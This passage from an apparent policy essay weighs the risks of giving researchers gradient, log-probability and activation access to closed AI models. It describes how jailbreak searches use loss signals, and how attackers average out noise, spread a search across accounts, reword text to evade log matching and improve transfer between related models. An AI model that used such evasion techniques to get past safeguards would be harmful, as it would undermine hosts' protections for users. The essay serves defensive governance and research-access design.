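| Time-limited access | Hinders slow searches | No effect | No effect | Search times on Gemini |
| Secure enclaves | No effect | Protects weights, not attacks | No effect | Unproven on large models |
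| Disclosure agreements | No effect | Deters | Speeds up repair | Repairs after the joint tests |

A host can also make values coarser by adding random noise, but an attacker can average it out by repeating the query. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 repeats has an error of about 0.1. To prevent this, the host would need to limit repeats or return the same noisy value each time. Even then, moderate noise may not be enough, since Labunets and colleagues succeeded with a noisy loss returned in shuffled order.

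Limits on the number of queries would have to be severe, because Labunets and colleagues got good results in a simulation on an open Gemma model with about 125 candidates per step, an eighth of the number they used on Gemini. Slowing down the replies might work better. The 90 jobs for each of their test cases took about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro. If the service returned results once a day, the same search would take three months. A patient attacker could run many searches at once, and much of the success on 1.0 Pro came in the first third of the search, but the delay would still give the host weeks to notice the attack. The delay would also be tolerable for studies that run a few large experiments.

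Attacks found on a separate checkpoint are less useful against the production model, but how much less depends on what else the attacker has. The loss signal from Gemini 1.0 Pro helped much less on later versions, and Tan and colleagues' suffixes often failed on fine-tuned descendants. But Tan and colleagues about doubled the success of transferred attacks by guiding the search with the parent's activations and several descendants they had made themselves. A host that relies on a separate checkpoint therefore shouldn't offer several close relatives of its current product. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggests letting researchers study how a model's behaviour develops during training, which the host could allow on a retired model.

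Fixed menus let researchers run only operations the host has approved. According to Bluemke and colleagues, an initiative involving Twitter, Microsoft and three governments planned to use such software to let outsiders audit recommendation systems. Menus most restrict researchers who invent new methods, because the host must approve each method before they can try it. NDIF can accept almost any experiment because its models are open.

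A host may not be able to spot a search in its logs while it is happening. Labunets and colleagues' training jobs, for example, looked like ordinary ones. Logs would be more useful after a leak. The host could compare production requests with every text tried on the interface, not only the attacks researchers reported, and trace any match to an account. An attacker could reword the text to avoid a match, but many automatically generated suffixes stop working after small changes. Nobody appears to have published a test of such matching.

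Secure enclaves, which isolate a computation from whoever operates the machine, mainly protect the model and the evaluator's data. Tlaie and Farrell consider them the most promising way to keep both private but don't know whether enclaves can handle models with billions of parameters. Enclaves could even make jailbreaks harder to control if they hide evaluators' prompts from the host, because the host would then have no log to search.

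Time limits also fit the problem poorly, because the EU Code's 20 business days leave plenty of time for a 15-hour search. Automatic expiry still helps against thieves who find an old password. The window's timing may matter more than its length, because if evaluators work before a model's release, the host can fix what they find before the public gets access.

Hurel and colleagues list controls separately for each risk. For jailbreaks, the technical controls are sandboxed fine-tuning and restricted access to the components used in training on human feedback. They also list coordinated disclosure, time-limited access for testers and responsible disclosure agreements. None of these directly limits access to log-probabilities, gradients or activations. Interfaces limited to a defined task and reviews of query patterns could hinder a search for attacks, but a host that followed only the jailbreak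 list would miss them because they appear under a different risk, the reconstruction of a company's methods.

Some controls in Hurel and colleagues' other lists also apply to leaked attacks, including vetting, staff screening, session logs, rules for storing transcripts and environments that prevent file exports. An export block might stop a large file of results, but a researcher could photograph a short jailbreak or write it down. For dangerous capabilities, Hurel and colleagues also propose a duty to report discoveries within a set number of hours and legal protection for good-faith research. Applying the same deadline to jailbreaks would shorten the time before they are fixed. Tlaie and Farrell warn that such agreements shouldn't weaken protections for whistleblowers.

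Vetting has failed before. Hurel and colleagues describe how Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on a public file-sharing network. One leak can be enough to defeat vetting when the host can't take back what it has shared, though this case doesn't show how likely a given researcher is to leak.

### Objections

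Findings about an older checkpoint may not apply to the model people use now. Gao and colleagues found that even light fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, and a refusal direction found in one version may have shifted in the next. One solution is to let researchers explore freely on the older checkpoint and then submit a finished experiment for the host to run on the current model. The host would return summary results but no scores for individual texts. This takes staff time, and researchers must trust that the host used the current model. Bluemke and colleagues point out that cryptographic methods could prove which version the host ran, though they may be slow on very large models.

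Anyone can get gradients from open models, which is a reason to worry less about exposing a closed model's gradients. Attacks developed on open models already count towards s₀. If they raised it from 12% to 16% in the worked example, the gain from the signal would fall from 7 points to 3. But Meade and colleagues found that such attacks transfer unreliably between unrelated models, so signals from the target can still raise an attacker's success rate. Open models also reduce the benefit of a research interface. If researchers can answer a question on Llama, a host has little reason to expose a closed model's signals to answer it.

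The concern that vetting favours established institutions is more serious, because vetting can exclude people who would find something. Barton-Cooper, for example, discovered his universal jailbreak while at a research training programme. The formula from the worked example also sets a low bar for admitting another team. A team with a 1% annual chance of leaking would need to find only one weakness that others would miss in about 170 years of access (0.0058 a year). With a 20% chance, it would need to find one in about nine years. These figures rest on an invented gain and assume that the host can repair what the team finds, but they suggest judging applicants by how likely they are to leak an attack, and prestige is a poor measure of that.

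A host that vets applicants also has an interest in excluding its critics. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that policymakers create an access programme with an independent intermediary. GovAI suggests that companies could let a neutral third party decide which uses to permit. An intermediary could verify identities and security practices without giving the host a veto over the research topic. Identity checks matter even for a fairly open programme because, as Labunets and colleagues note, an attacker could spread a search across several accounts.

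Some jailbreaks are also hard to repair without blocking harmless requests, as Anthropic found with Fable 5. If the host can't repair a weakness, finding it early prevents much less harm, and a leak causes more. If the host could repair only half of the weaknesses that the vetted teams found, the teams would need to find 0.58 a year instead of 0.29. The host could still respond to an early warning by delaying a release or restricting a feature. But if it has no workable repair for a whole class of attacks, it should be slower to expose signals that make those attacks easier to find.

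### A replay test

Hosts could replace most of the invented numbers in the worked example with measurements by routinely replaying every attack found through the research interface on an isolated copy of the production deployment. The copy would have the same system prompt, filters and classifiers as production. Isolating it would keep the attacks out of ordinary user logs and avoid banning the researchers' accounts.

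The researchers would first submit the finished texts, so that nobody could pick the best ones after seeing the results. The host would rerun the texts on the research interface, since some would have worked only by luck. It would then run a paired test on the current model, with the filters off and then on.

The same requests would also need three controls:

- the plain request, with no attack added
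- the best attack a tester can develop without the interface, given the same number of tries in production
- a random-search control, to show how much the signal itself contributed

The difference in score between the researchers' attack and the tester's best attack estimates s₁ − s₀ in the formula. All the attacks need to be scored the same way, preferably by someone who doesn't know which method produced each reply.

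Small tests can't reliably detect modest differences. A host would need about 415 requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 19% and 12% at the usual 5% significance level. Testing every method on the same requests would reduce that number, and hosts could combine results from several projects that used the same signal.

Steering experiments need a different procedure because they produce no text to replay. The host could give a tester a fixed amount of time to find a prompt with the same effect. If the tester fails, the host should record how long the search lasted, since a longer one might have succeeded.

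The host would repeat the test after each model update and record how long each repair took. This would show how quickly attacks from an older checkpoint lose their effect and whether repairs stop new searches as well as the stored texts. Researchers would need stable version names, which Mozilla also recommends, to interpret the results.

A collection of working attacks would be valuable to thieves. The host or an independent body would have to store it securely, limit who can read it and delete attacks that are no longer needed. Whoever holds it could still publish the success rates, controls and repair times. Hurel and colleagues ask for real-world data of this kind to refine their ratings.

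The host should decide in advance what results would change its policy. It might start by giving log-probabilities to ten vetted teams and also giving gradients to a few of them. If, after several hundred requests, the attacks found with gradients worked no better in production than those found with log-probabilities alone, it could offer gradients to the other teams. If they worked much better, it could provide gradients on an older checkpoint instead and run the test again.
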